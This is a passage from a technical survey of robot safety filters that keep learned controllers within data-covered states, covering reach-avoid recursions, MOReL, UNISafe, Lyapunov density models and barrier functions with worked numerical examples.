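where κ is a positive constant that puts uncertainty on the same scale as ℓ. The result is negative if z is a known failure or if u exceeds τ. Because u depends on the previous state and action, the recursion has to treat z and u together as the state.

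Suppose a robot starts at A and has to reach G through either B or C. From B it could also fall into a known failure, F. Let τ = 0.5 and κ = 1, and let r be 1 at G and −1 elsewhere. The value of a step is the smaller of the margin at the state it leads to and the best value available from that state, so we calculate values backwards from G and F.

| Step | ℓ at its end | u | Combined margin | Value, known failures only | Value with departures |
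|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| B to F | −1 | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C to G | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A to B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| A to C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The robot goes through B, which is farther from any obstacle, when only known failures count, and through C when departures count too. The data cover the step from A to B well, but B is now a dead end because its only exits are a departure and a failure. The recursion detects this one step in advance, whereas a simple alarm on u would go off only as the robot left B.

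If the robot could also wait at B, then B would count as safe in the version without a goal, because waiting forever avoids every failure. A filter of this kind can therefore keep a robot safe even if the robot never finishes its task.

### MOReL

Reinforcement learning researchers had already used a similar construction. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a controller from a fixed set of recordings. If the program plans with a learned dynamics model, it tends to find the places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards.

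*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) prevents this by changing the model. A state-action pair counts as known if the predicted distribution of the next state is guaranteed to be within α of the true one in total variation. Every other pair leads to an artificial state, HALT, which the system can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at each step.

They prove a limit on how far a controller's value in the changed model can exceed its value in reality. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, total returns lie between −100 and 100. If the distribution of initial states is known, the excess is at most 19,800α. An α of 0.001 allows an excess of about 20, but an α of 0.01 allows 198, almost the whole range. The changed model can also undervalue a controller that visits unknown pairs. A first visit at step 100 adds up to 73 to the possible undervaluation, while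 a first visit at step 1,000 adds less than 0.01.

In practice, Kidambi and colleagues have no guaranteed α. They train four networks and call a pair unknown if any two of the networks' predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. On 20 combinations of simulated walking robots and datasets, MOReL had the best result in 12, and the best earlier method led in 5. Planning with the unchanged model worked about as well as some earlier methods at first, but on three of the four robots its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, as one would expect if the planner had begun to exploit the model's errors.

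MOReL maximises an average, so its controller may run a small risk of reaching HALT to gain higher rewards elsewhere. The minimum in the reach-avoid recursion rules out this trade-off.

### UNISafe and the imagined escape

Safety filters for robots with cameras need a model of what the camera will see. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model, which compresses each image into a latent state z and predicts the next latent state from z and the action. A classifier trained on labelled images provides ℓ(z), so the failure can be hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories then produces the value function and a fallback controller.

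Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Seo and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which no training trajectory enters. When the car drives into that region in the world model's predictions, it jumps to a safe place in the next predicted image. The value function therefore learns that driving into the region is harmless.

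UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built in response, adds departures from the training data to the failure set through the combined margin. It has to score transitions, because the imagined state after the jump looks like an ordinary training image and only the jump is unfamiliar. This explains the earlier lane-keeping results, where the density of latent states alone identified 56 per cent of unsafe states, the density of states and actions 87 per cent, and ensemble disagreement 95 per cent. The fallback controllers based on these measures kept the car safe in 64, 77 and 97 per cent of trajectories respectively.

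The ensemble consists of five or ten small networks, separate from the world model. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next latent state. Their disagreement is the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K values of H

where H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, −log ∫p². This entropy has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians, so no sampling is needed. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means a distance Δ apart and the same standard deviation σ,

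u = −log( ½ + ½ exp(−Δ²/4σ²) )

If the means agree, u is zero however large the noise is. If the means are 1.32 and 3, u is 0.69 when the standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.08 when it is 2. The variance of the two means is 0.71 in both cases, so the cases would count as equally uncertain if we used that variance instead of u.

At each step, the filter overrides the task controller if the proposed action has u above τ or the predicted next state has a value at or below a small threshold δ.

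Counting departures helps less when the recordings already cover failure well. Seo and colleagues trained filters for a car avoiding a central obstacle, using 1,000 careful trajectories plus a varying number of random ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly. Without random trajectories, filters that counted only known failures scored 50 per cent, and those that also counted departures scored 84 per cent. With 50 random trajectories, the scores were 84 and 93 per cent, and with 500, both were 97 per cent.

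### Block plucking and Jenga

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and ran each filter with the same task controller from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Timed out | Actions overridden |
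|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Model and filter trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| With departures, ensemble divergence (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With departures, total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With departures, largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| With departures, flow density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

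Adding departures from the data to the known failures reduced the failure rate from 30 to 20 per cent. The success rate rose by only four percentage points, because many of the runs that would have failed timed out instead.

UNISafe failed less often than the filters that leave out departures, but slightly more often than the variant with total ensemble variance, which failed in 18 per cent of runs. That difference of two points over 1,000 runs could be chance, but it means UNISafe did not have the lowest failure rate, as Seo and colleagues write it did. UNISafe's advantage over the variant is that it finishes more tasks, since the variant also timed out in 28 per cent of runs.

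With a different task controller, which imitated recorded demonstrations, the filter for known failures raised the failure rate from 44 per cent without a filter to 51 per cent. One likely reason is that a fallback controller trained on escapes that exist only in a model's predictions can choose dangerous actions. UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 15 per cent, but 28 per cent of its runs timed out.

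In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga. Of the 720 training trajectories, 90 ended in failure. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with UNISafe, compared with 82 per cent with the filter based only on known failures. They gave that filter a stricter threshold, δ = 0.2 instead of 0.05, because its values were too optimistic, so the choice of threshold did not disadvantage it. But a replay tests only whether a filter intervenes in time. A filter that stopped the arm immediately would have scored perfectly, and the experiment did not measure how many blocks the arm could still extract. The initial arrangement of blocks was also nearly the same in every trial.

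### Departure without harm, and harm without departure

When a trajectory leaves the training data, there is no evidence about what happens next, but it may be perfectly safe. Seo and colleagues faced this problem in their car experiments, where a car that avoided the central obstacle could drive out of the recorded area to where there was nothing to hit. To keep the filter from penalising this, they tracked the car's true position and switched off the departure penalty outside the area. An engineer can do this only if they know independently that the uncovered region is safe.

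Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a similar drawback on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they disturbed the world model by changing its time step or delaying its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they compared. But it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, repeatedly switched to the fallback controller and stalled.

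They also found that harm can occur without departure. In one experiment, a car entered a slippery zone that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's predictions continued to agree, u stayed below τ, and the car crashed. Their filter compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes more conservative as the error grows. It does not avoid regions merely because they are unfamiliar, since the model may be accurate there.

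In hardware replays with an arm throwing a tomato into a bin, both filters prevented many failures when the arm jerked suddenly. With delayed images, the new filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any of the others, including UNISafe. But the new filter can react only after the model has made an error, so it cannot replace a check made before the robot moves.

A system may also start outside the data. The score u is defined for transitions, so an initial state has no score, and Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts somewhere familiar. In case it doesn't, they add a rule that the robot halts and asks for help if even the fallback action has u above τ. In the Jenga setup, a change in the target block's colour did not trigger the rule, but a drastically different scene did. Halting is a reasonable last resort for an arm at a table but not for a quadrotor in flight.

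At B in the graph, every option is bad, and κ determines which one the robot chooses. With κ = 1, the departure has a value of −0.4 and the known failure −1, so the robot departs. With κ = 5, the departure's value falls to −2, so the robot chooses the known failure. The sign of V is the same in both cases, so the set of states that pass the test does not depend on κ. An engineer who cares what the robot does after the covered options run out has to choose κ by deciding how bad an unknown outcome is compared with a known one.

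Two other studies from 2026 concern how cautious a filter should be. Existing filters rely on the world model's ordinary predictions, which can make an action look safer than it is. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, therefore let an imaginary opponent choose the worst next latent state that is still plausible. They exclude out-of-distribution states from the opponent's options, because an impossible outcome could make a safe action look dangerous and the filter too cautious. In their hardware experiments with safety filters, failures fell from 44 to 13 per cent. However, the filter assumes, without proof, that the data cover the outcomes that can really happen, so it will not prepare for a possible outcome that is unlike the data.

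Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, examine how cautious a filter must be because of the latent state itself. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe transitions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject them all to reject the unsafe ones. To accept no recorded hazard, the filter must therefore reject at least the share of all safe transitions that fall in these mixed cells.

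Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task. A separate encoder trained only on the labels had the smallest share of safe transitions in mixed cells, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. They also calibrate their thresholds on held-out unsafe actions, which limits how often the filter accepts an unsafe action. This calibration requires examples of failure, which are available for known failures but not for departures from the data.

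### Hard failures and graded penalties

One can also subtract a penalty λu from the reward at every step instead of treating departure as a failure. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL, which cuts trajectories off at unknown state-action pairs, with MOPO, a similar method that uses graded penalties. A graded penalty needs no threshold, so two transitions with almost the same u are treated almost the same. But it lets the controller accept more uncertainty in exchange for more reward.

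In the graph, suppose the route through B earns 15 because it is shorter, and the route through C earns 10. The uncertainties along them add up to 1.1 and 0.4, respectively. With λ = 0.5, the route through B is worth 14.45 and the route through C is worth 9.8, so the robot departs from the data. It prefers C once λ exceeds about 7.1. When λ exceeds 25, the penalties on the well-covered route through C exceed its reward, and the robot does better by staying at A. A penalty that applies only to departures avoids this, because the route through C is still worth 10 however large the penalty is.

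In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study penalties that apply only to failures. They prove that, for deterministic systems under mild assumptions, some finite penalty makes the best controller avoid failure wherever possible and still perform the task as well as the safety constraint allows. Any larger penalty also works, but engineers often cannot calculate the smallest penalty that works, and a very large one can make learning difficult. The theorem applies to departures from the data if they belong to the failure set, but it does not cover a penalty of λu on every transition.

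The state after a departure also needs a suitable reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends trajectories in a state with zero reward instead of a large negative reward. This discourages departure if the robot would otherwise earn positive rewards. But if every step has a negative reward, as in a task where the robot should finish quickly, the robot could get a higher total reward by departing.

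Seo and colleagues tested a graded penalty on block plucking, with λ = 0.5. The resulting task controller failed in 63 per cent of runs, and in 95 per cent of runs on a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced these failure rates to 26 and 36 per cent, with a further 33 and 23 per cent of runs timing out. They conclude that a soft penalty is insufficient for safety. The experiment supports this for λ = 0.5, but a larger value might have done better.

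### Learned filters and formal verification

UNISafe's value function does not prove safety, as its failure rate of 20 per cent shows. The world model, classifier, ensemble, value function and fallback controller are all trained networks, and the conformal guarantee covers only how often the ensemble rejects familiar transitions. Seo and colleagues state that the filter does not formally guarantee zero failures.

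Even the recursion they solve is an approximation. To make learning converge, they use

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z⁺) }

with a discount factor γ. If ℓ(z) is 1 and the best next value is −0.05, a γ of 0.9 gives V(z) = 0.055, which marks a doomed state as safe. With γ = 0.9999, the final setting in their experiments, the value is correctly negative, but slightly smaller errors of the same kind remain possible. Hsu and colleagues prove that their discounted version of the full reach-avoid problem errs only on the safe side. That proof concerns the exact solution, so for neural networks they treat the learned controller as untrusted and add a supervisor that checks it by predicting ahead.

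In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) give a formally verified counterpart for smaller problems, using networks with up to five hidden layers. They divide a chosen set of states into cells, treat everything outside the set as one absorbing state, and compute rigorous bounds on the probability of moving from one cell to another under each action. From these bounds they find the strategy with the best guaranteed probability of completing the task without leaving the set.

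Their set does not come from data, and the guarantee holds for the network plus Gaussian noise. An engineer could adapt the method by sending every uncovered cell-action pair to the absorbing state, as MOReL does. The result would apply to the real system only if the transition bounds also accounted for the model's error inside D.

The value assigned to the absorbing state also matters if the engineer wants a bound on the margin and not just a yes or no. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) requires this value to be no higher than the lowest margin anywhere, because a real trajectory can leave the analysed set, come back and then reach a state worse than any outside the set. The −0.4 for the step from B to G correctly marks a departure but is too high to meet this requirement, since the robot could still end up at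 F, where the margin is −1.

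## Staying in covered states indefinitely

In the last section's graph, the data covered the step from A to B well, but the only ways out of B were a departure and a failure. A coverage check on that step alone would have passed, and a check over any fixed number of steps can miss a dead end further ahead. To keep a system in covered states forever, an engineer needs a set of covered pairs that the system never has to leave.

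### Control invariance for state-action pairs

*Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) calls such dead ends irrecoverable states. Its example is a drone that avoids collisions only one time step ahead, so it flies towards a tree until it is too close to turn.

A set S of state-action pairs is control-invariant if, for every pair (x, a) in S, there is a next action a′ such that (f(x, a), a′) is also in S. A system that starts in S can therefore stay there forever by choosing such an action at each step. If S lies inside the covered region D, this also keeps the trajectory in D.

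The definition needs actions as well as states. Suppose x⁺ = 1.2x + a and the recordings contain every state from −1 to 1, but only actions between −0.05 and 0.05. At x = 0.9, an action of −0.18 would hold the state in place, so [−1, 1] is control-invariant as a set of states. But the recordings contain no such action, and the recorded actions move the state to at least 1.03.

If the controller is fixed, the closed loop must never leave the set, a property called forward invariance. In the running example, where x⁺ = 1.2x with an error of up to 0.05, an interval [−s, s] would have to satisfy 1.2s + 0.05 ≤ s, which is impossible. If the closed loop were x⁺ = 0.8x with the same error, the condition would be 0.8s + 0.05 ≤ s, and every s from 0.25 to 1 would work. Smaller intervals fail because the model error can push the state out of them.

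### Lyapunov density models

In control theory, a control Lyapunov function gives every state an energy that some action can always keep from rising. A system that starts with low energy can therefore stay at low energy. Kang and colleagues carry this idea over to data. Let E(x, a) = −log p(x, a), which is low where the data are dense. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G that satisfies two conditions at every pair:

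1. There is a next action a′ with G(f(x, a), a′) ≤ G(x, a).
2. G(x, a) ≥ E(x, a).

The set of pairs with G(x, a) ≤ −log c is control-invariant and lies inside the density level set D_c. From any pair in the set, condition 1 gives a next action at which G is no higher, so the next pair is also in the set, and by induction the system can stay there forever. Condition 2 makes E at most −log c throughout the set, so every pair in it has a density of at least c.

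The density model E meets condition 2 but usually not condition 1. If E has an upper limit, a constant above that limit meets both conditions, but each of its level sets is either empty or the whole space, so it is useless. The best choice is the function with the largest level sets:

G(x₀, a₀) = min over future actions of max over t ≥ 0 of E(x_t, a_t)

The maximum gives the value of E at the worst-covered pair on a trajectory, and the minimum is taken over trajectories, so exp(−G) is the best achievable worst density from now on. If G is continuous, each of its level sets is the largest control-invariant set inside the corresponding D_c. This is because, if a pair belongs to any control-invariant set inside D_c, some future trajectory keeps E at or below −log c, so G can't be higher than that.

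Nobody can search over infinitely long futures directly, so Kang and colleagues start with G = E and repeat an update, called a backup:

G(x, a) ← max{ E(x, a), min over a′ of G(f(x, a), a′) }

After k rounds, G accounts for the next k steps. Its values never decrease between rounds, and they converge to the closed form wherever it is finite. Apart from the sign, the recursion is the same as the safety filter's, with log-density as the margin. The filter uses a threshold fixed in advance, but computing G once gives an invariant set for every density level.

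### Five states by hand

Suppose a system has five states and seven possible steps, with the probabilities below. Logarithms are to base 2, so a probability of 1/8 gives E = 3.

| Step | Probability | E | G after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 to 4 | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
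| 4 to 5 | 1/8 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 to 5 | 1/16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 to 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first round, the value of the step from state 4 to state 5 rises from 3 to 4, because both steps out of state 5 have E = 4. This raises the value of the step from state 2 to state 4 in the second round, which raises the value of the step from state 1 to state 2 in the third. No values change in the fourth round.

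With c = 1/8, a pair counts as covered if E is at most 3, which admits five of the seven steps. Only two of them also have G ≤ 3, the step from 1 to 3 and the step from 3 to itself. The step from 1 to 2 has a higher probability than the step from 1 to 3, but after two more covered steps the system reaches state 5, where no available step is covered, including the one back to 1.

A planner that checks four steps ahead would avoid this trap. In any deterministic system with n states, checking n steps is enough, because a path that long visits some state twice and the system can then repeat the loop forever. Continuous systems have no such limit on how many steps a planner may need to check.

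### A density constraint that fails at every horizon

Kang and colleagues prove that no planning horizon works for every dataset, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the data distribution exactly. In their construction the states and actions are whole numbers, x⁺ = x + a, the system starts at 0, and the reward at each step is a. For a planning horizon of H steps, they choose this data distribution:

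- At each state from 0 to H − 1, the action +1 has probability 1/(2(H + 1)).
- At each state from 0 down to −(H − 1), the action −1 has the same probability, as does the action 0 at state −H.
- At state H, the same probability is spread evenly over a large number of different actions.

With H = 10, each ordinary pair has a probability of 1/22. If a thousand actions share the probability at state 10, each has only 1/22,000.

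The planner plans ten steps ahead from state 0. Moving right earns the most reward and stays within the data for all ten steps, so the planner takes the first step right. From state 1 onwards, the data contain only the action +1, so the system must either leave the data at once or continue to state 10 and leave there. Moving left would have led to state −10, where the system could have stayed within the data indefinitely by taking the action 0. The Lyapunov density model assigns a high value to every step to the right, including the first, so a constraint on G makes the planner go left.

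A planner with a horizon of 11 would have avoided this trap, but it would fail on the same construction with H = 11. Kang and colleagues describe how such data might arise. A player walks left or right and, if the game isn't over after H moves, tries one random action and stops recording. Recordings that end at a fixed time limit could plausibly leave a similar edge in the data's coverage.

### Data from a stabilising controller

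How much of D is control-invariant depends on which actions the data contain. In the system with x⁺ = 1.2x + a and recorded actions between −0.05 and 0.05, those actions can keep |x| from growing only if 0.2|x| ≤ 0.05. The largest invariant set therefore covers the states from −0.25 to 0.25, a quarter of the recorded range. If the actions had instead come from the controller a = −0.4x with the same amount of noise, each state could move to 0.8x, and the system could stay covered from every state between −1 and 1.

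Kang and colleagues found the same contrast in their two-dimensional system that spirals outwards. With actions drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, the invariant set at a high density level was very small and close to the origin. The set kept most of the original dense region's volume when the data came from a noisy stabilising controller. They also tried data arranged in a ring, where the system's own rotation, with suitable actions, can keep it circling, but some covered starting points still lead inevitably out of the data.

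These calculations used the exact dynamics on a grid of about four million state-action cells and took about a minute on a laptop. At the same resolution per dimension, a grid for a quadrotor's 16 dimensions would be far too large.

### Hopper, lunar lander and glucose experiments

For larger systems, Kang and colleagues train a neural network for G on recorded transitions. The recorded next state replaces f in the backup, so this step needs no dynamics model. A second network, the policy ψ, learns to choose the action with the lowest G, because searching over all continuous actions would be too slow. Since ψ could choose actions for which G is wrongly low, the training loss also raises G for actions that are not in the data.

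They tested the result on three simulated tasks. A one-legged hopper with 12 state variables had to reach a target position, a lunar lander with eight had to land on a pad, and an insulin controller had to keep a simulated patient's blood glucose near a set level. The datasets had 8.5 million, 1.65 million and one million transitions. At each step, the controller sampled between one and eight thousand actions, discarded those that broke the constraint, and took the one that a learned dynamics model predicted would earn the most reward. If none passed, it used the action from ψ.

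The controller earned a higher reward on all three tasks with the constraint on G than with a constraint on density, a constraint on the disagreement among five dynamics models, or no constraint. Each constraint used its own best threshold. Without a constraint, the controller rarely completed the task.

When the threshold was loose, the controller exploited the model's errors and the hopper fell over. When it was very strict, the hopper stood still, which kept it within the training data but got it no closer to the target. At an intermediate setting, the hopper reached the target by hopping.

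All the controllers planned only one step ahead, so the density constraint was tested in its most short-sighted form. The experiments don't show how much of the advantage would remain against a density constraint applied over ten or twenty steps.

Kang and colleagues also had no objective way to decide whether a trajectory had left the data, so they counted failures, such as the hopper falling. This is a reasonable rough measure because their data consist mostly of states without failure, but a hopper can be in an unfamiliar posture without falling. Before training G for the hopper and the lander, they also labelled the points where a recording ended early as having low density. Part of the improvement may therefore come from these labels, which mark failures, rather than from looking ahead.

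*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) builds on this work and relies even more on the learned model. Its transformer predicts several trajectories from the current state, keeps segments that meet a Lyapunov condition, and continues from them as a prompt. The paper reports that this cut costs and failures by up to half on simulated robots. However, the method's density comes partly from predicted trajectories, so a state could count as familiar because the model wrongly predicts visiting it often.

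### What the error analysis requires

A learned G contains errors, and Kang and colleagues bound their effect. Let γ be a discount factor that multiplies the next step's value in the backup, e₁ the average error of fitting G in each round, and e₂ the largest error in the estimated log-density at any pair. If the learned G is at most −log c at the start, then after many rounds of training there is a sequence of actions with

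log p(x_t, a_t) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ ( log c − R e₁ exp(e₂) / (c(1 − γ)) ) − e₂

at each later step t. The factor γ⁻ᵗ grows exponentially, so the bound soon becomes useless. Even if e₁ and e₂ are zero, with c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the guaranteed density is about 0.002 after 100 steps and 3 × 10⁻⁸ after 200. Without a discount, the bound need not weaken over time, but this version assumes that the system eventually settles where G and E nearly agree. The hopper and lander experiments used no discount, and the glucose experiment used γ = 0.9.

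The constant R is meant to describe how much the density can change along a trajectory. Kang and colleagues define it as the largest factor by which the density can rise. But the step of their proof that uses R needs a limit on how far the density can fall, and no finite limit exists if a trajectory can reach a pair with zero density.

Two other requirements are hard to meet in a safety proof. The bound requires e₂ to hold at every pair, or at all but a known fraction of them, and fitting a flow doesn't guarantee this. The bound also turns the average error e₁ into a limit on the error at a single pair, which works only when individual pairs have positive probability. For continuous states, Kang and colleagues can bound only the volume of the region where G is badly wrong, and a trajectory might pass through that region. The theorem also shows only that a suitable sequence of actions exists,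 not that the controller will choose it.

### Barrier functions

Control engineers have an older tool for keeping a system inside a set. A control barrier function B is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. At every state, some action must satisfy

Ḃ(x, a) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, B may fall quickly. As B approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the system cannot cross the boundary.

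A safety filter can enforce this condition by replacing each proposed action with the closest one that meets it. For example, let the state x change at the rate 0.2x + a, where a is the action, with B(x) = 1 − x² and α(B) = B. At x = 0.5, the filter allows any action up to 0.65. At x = 0.9 the limit is about −0.07, and at the boundary, x = 1, it is −0.2, which cancels the outward drift. If the dynamics are linear in the action, as they are here, finding the closest action is a quadratic program that a computer can solve about a thousand times a second.

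Even when the dynamics are known, finding B is difficult for all but small systems. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks as barrier functions, and some researchers define the set from the data itself.

### In-distribution barrier functions

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains B from safe demonstrations alone, so it has to generate examples of states outside the data. A separate network learns which actions the demonstrators tend to take in each state. The method samples random actions at recorded states. If an action is unlikely enough, the method predicts the next state with the learned dynamics model and labels that state unsafe. Training makes B positive at recorded states and negative at the generated ones, and penalises violations of the barrier condition at recorded pairs.

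The generated states are a weak point because they come from querying the dynamics model at unfamiliar state-action pairs, where it is least reliable. An unusual action can also lead to a familiar state, which then gets both labels. Because B depends only on the state, the filter can choose an unrecorded action if the model predicts that the next states will be familiar, whereas a Lyapunov density model would reject that action.

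The tests used camera images of two simulated tasks, with a controller that ignored obstacles. The filter reduced the share of time a robot spent in collision or outside its room from 47 to 0.3 per cent, and the share of time a car in a corridor spent in collision from 81 to 1.6 per cent. A filter that only rejected unlikely actions reached 2.5 and 8.8 per cent at its strictest setting, and changed the controller's actions much more. Filters based on disagreement between several models hardly helped. When none of 200 sampled actions passed, these competing filters let the original action through, which probably made them look worse. Collisions again stand in for departures from covered states, since the demonstrations contain no collisions.

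Castañeda and colleagues state that they have no guarantee of invariance, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points. B may violate them between those points.

Later tests gave mixed results. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) compared the method with their own, which lowers B at states that random actions are predicted to reach. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal and the share that had a collision, for controllers that imitate either all the recordings or only the safe ones.

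| Task and recordings imitated | No filter: goal / collision | In-distribution barrier | Conservative barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation, all | 96% / 22% | 10% / 3% | 95% / 0% |
| 2D navigation, safe only | 94% / 6% | 8% / 0% | 93% / 0% |
| Camera navigation, all | 98% / 36% | 96% / 14% | 86% / 0% |
| Camera navigation, safe only | 92% / 22% | 98% / 10% | 94% / 0% |

In the 2D task, the in-distribution filter prevented most collisions but also kept the robot from reaching its goal. Tabbara and Sibai attribute this failure to closely spaced trajectories, which caused many of the generated "unsafe" states to fall on other recorded paths. They also found the method sensitive to the threshold for classifying an action as unlikely, and a poor choice could produce a B with the same value everywhere. On two simulated walking and swimming robots, the filter increased safety violations for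 four of five controllers.

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for the in-distribution filter, which raised the share of safe runs on a simulated car from 49 to 93 per cent. The paper's own method reached 98 per cent. It learns B with a recursion like the safety filter's and uses only recorded actions, so it never evaluates the consequences of unfamiliar ones. Training a barrier through a learned dynamics model instead lowered the share to 95 per cent. Both later studies propose a rival method, and both state that their barriers lack formal guarantees.

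### What a verifier would have to check

A verifier can use a learned function as a guess and prove the guess separately. For a fixed controller π, let S be the set where B(x) ≥ 0, restricted to a box because B may also be positive far from the data. The verifier then has to prove three statements:

- Every initial state is in S.
- For every x in S, the pair (x, π(x)) is in a trusted domain D with error bound ε.
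- For every x in S, every state within ε of the prediction g(x, π(x)) is in S.

These are the conditions of the earlier induction with S as the enclosure at every step, so meeting them proves that the real system stays covered forever. If S contains no unsafe state, the system also stays safe. Each query involves only one time step, so the queries don't grow with the horizon, whereas a step-by-step proof can hold for fewer initial states each time the horizon is extended.

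For a Lyapunov density model, S is a set of pairs and ψ supplies the next action. The verifier searches for a pair with G(x, a) ≤ −log c and a next state x⁺ within ε of g(x, a) such that G(x⁺, ψ(x⁺)) > −log c. If no such pair and next state exist, the level set is invariant under ψ. The check has to succeed for only one value of c, so G may violate its defining conditions elsewhere. The query contains the model, ψ and two copies of G. Each of these networks had 512 hidden units in Kang and colleagues' experiments, so a query would contain 2,048.

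Without ψ, the verifier would have the harder task of showing that every pair has a suitable next action. A filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step needs the same assurance that a solution will always exist. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) treats this property as persistent feasibility. It searches for a control-invariant set for a neural dynamics model and encodes the model with mixed-integer constraints.

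The verifier must also show that S lies inside D. A high estimated density isn't enough, because it gives no error bound. If S is too large, the engineer can try a stricter level. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) does this with a Lyapunov function, taking the largest level set that fits inside an estimated domain. It estimates that domain from simulated trajectories, so the containment is also an estimate.

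Existing tools can do parts of this. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) trains a controller so that states in one of its computed enclosures return to that enclosure, and confirms this with CROWN-style bounds. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) assumes that the barrier and the dynamics are both ReLU networks, which makes their composition a ReLU network too, and looks for an invariant set inside the learned candidate. In continuous time, the verifier has to bound Ḃ, which depends on the network's gradient as well as its output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends linear bounds to those gradients. None of the experiments with Lyapunov density models or in-distribution barrier functions included this kind of verification.

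Whether any invariant set exists can depend on the allowance for model error, ε. In the system with x⁺ = 1.2x + a and actions between −0.05 and 0.05, the largest invariant interval is [−0.25, 0.25] if the model is exact. It shrinks to [−0.15, 0.15] with ε = 0.02, and no invariant interval exists with ε = 0.05, because the error can cancel the strongest recorded action. With data from the stabilising controller, the whole interval [−1, 1] is invariant even with ε = 0.05, since 0.8 + 0.05 is less than 1.

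## Why the model can be wrong where data exist

Keeping a system in states covered by the training data protects it only if the model is accurate there, and nearby data do not guarantee accuracy. Researchers who rely on coverage acknowledge this. Kang and colleagues have to assume separately that the model's error halves each time the data density quadruples in order to bound the gap between planned and actual rewards. Seo and colleagues concede that predictions can be imprecise or biased even for familiar transitions, particularly in complex or noisy systems.

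### Average error and worst-case error

Training reduces the average error, but a proof depends on the largest error. Suppose one model is exact except in a region that holds 0.1 per cent of the data, where it is off by 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.001. A second model that is off by 0.05 everywhere has a higher mean squared error, 0.0025, but it satisfies the bound ε = 0.05. The first model's largest error is 20 times that bound.

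A set of 1,000 independent samples misses the region with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 samples. If engineers draw 1,000 samples for training and another 1,000 for testing, both sets miss the region about 14 per cent of the time. The model then has no training data from the region, and the test cannot reveal its errors there.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) applies the same calculation to dynamics models that a language model writes as code. In one test, a cart moves on a track with a wall, and the model is exact except that it omits the wall. With the wall at its farthest position, a random test run touches it with probability 0.0024, so 100 runs would all miss it 79 per cent of the time. The largest reward lies beyond the wall, so a planner using the model drives the cart into the wall in every episode,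 where it stays, although it could have collected a smaller reward on the other side of the track.

A learned model can still be wrong when its data cover the critical region. When the samples included contacts with the wall, or with a similar stop on a pendulum, GPT-5 models wrote the correct rule in 105 of 111 attempts, but they failed in all 156 attempts to recover an obstacle that was a disc or square in a plane. In the disc experiment with the widest coverage, a three-line least-squares fit found the disc from every sample, so the data contained enough information and the language model failed to use it.

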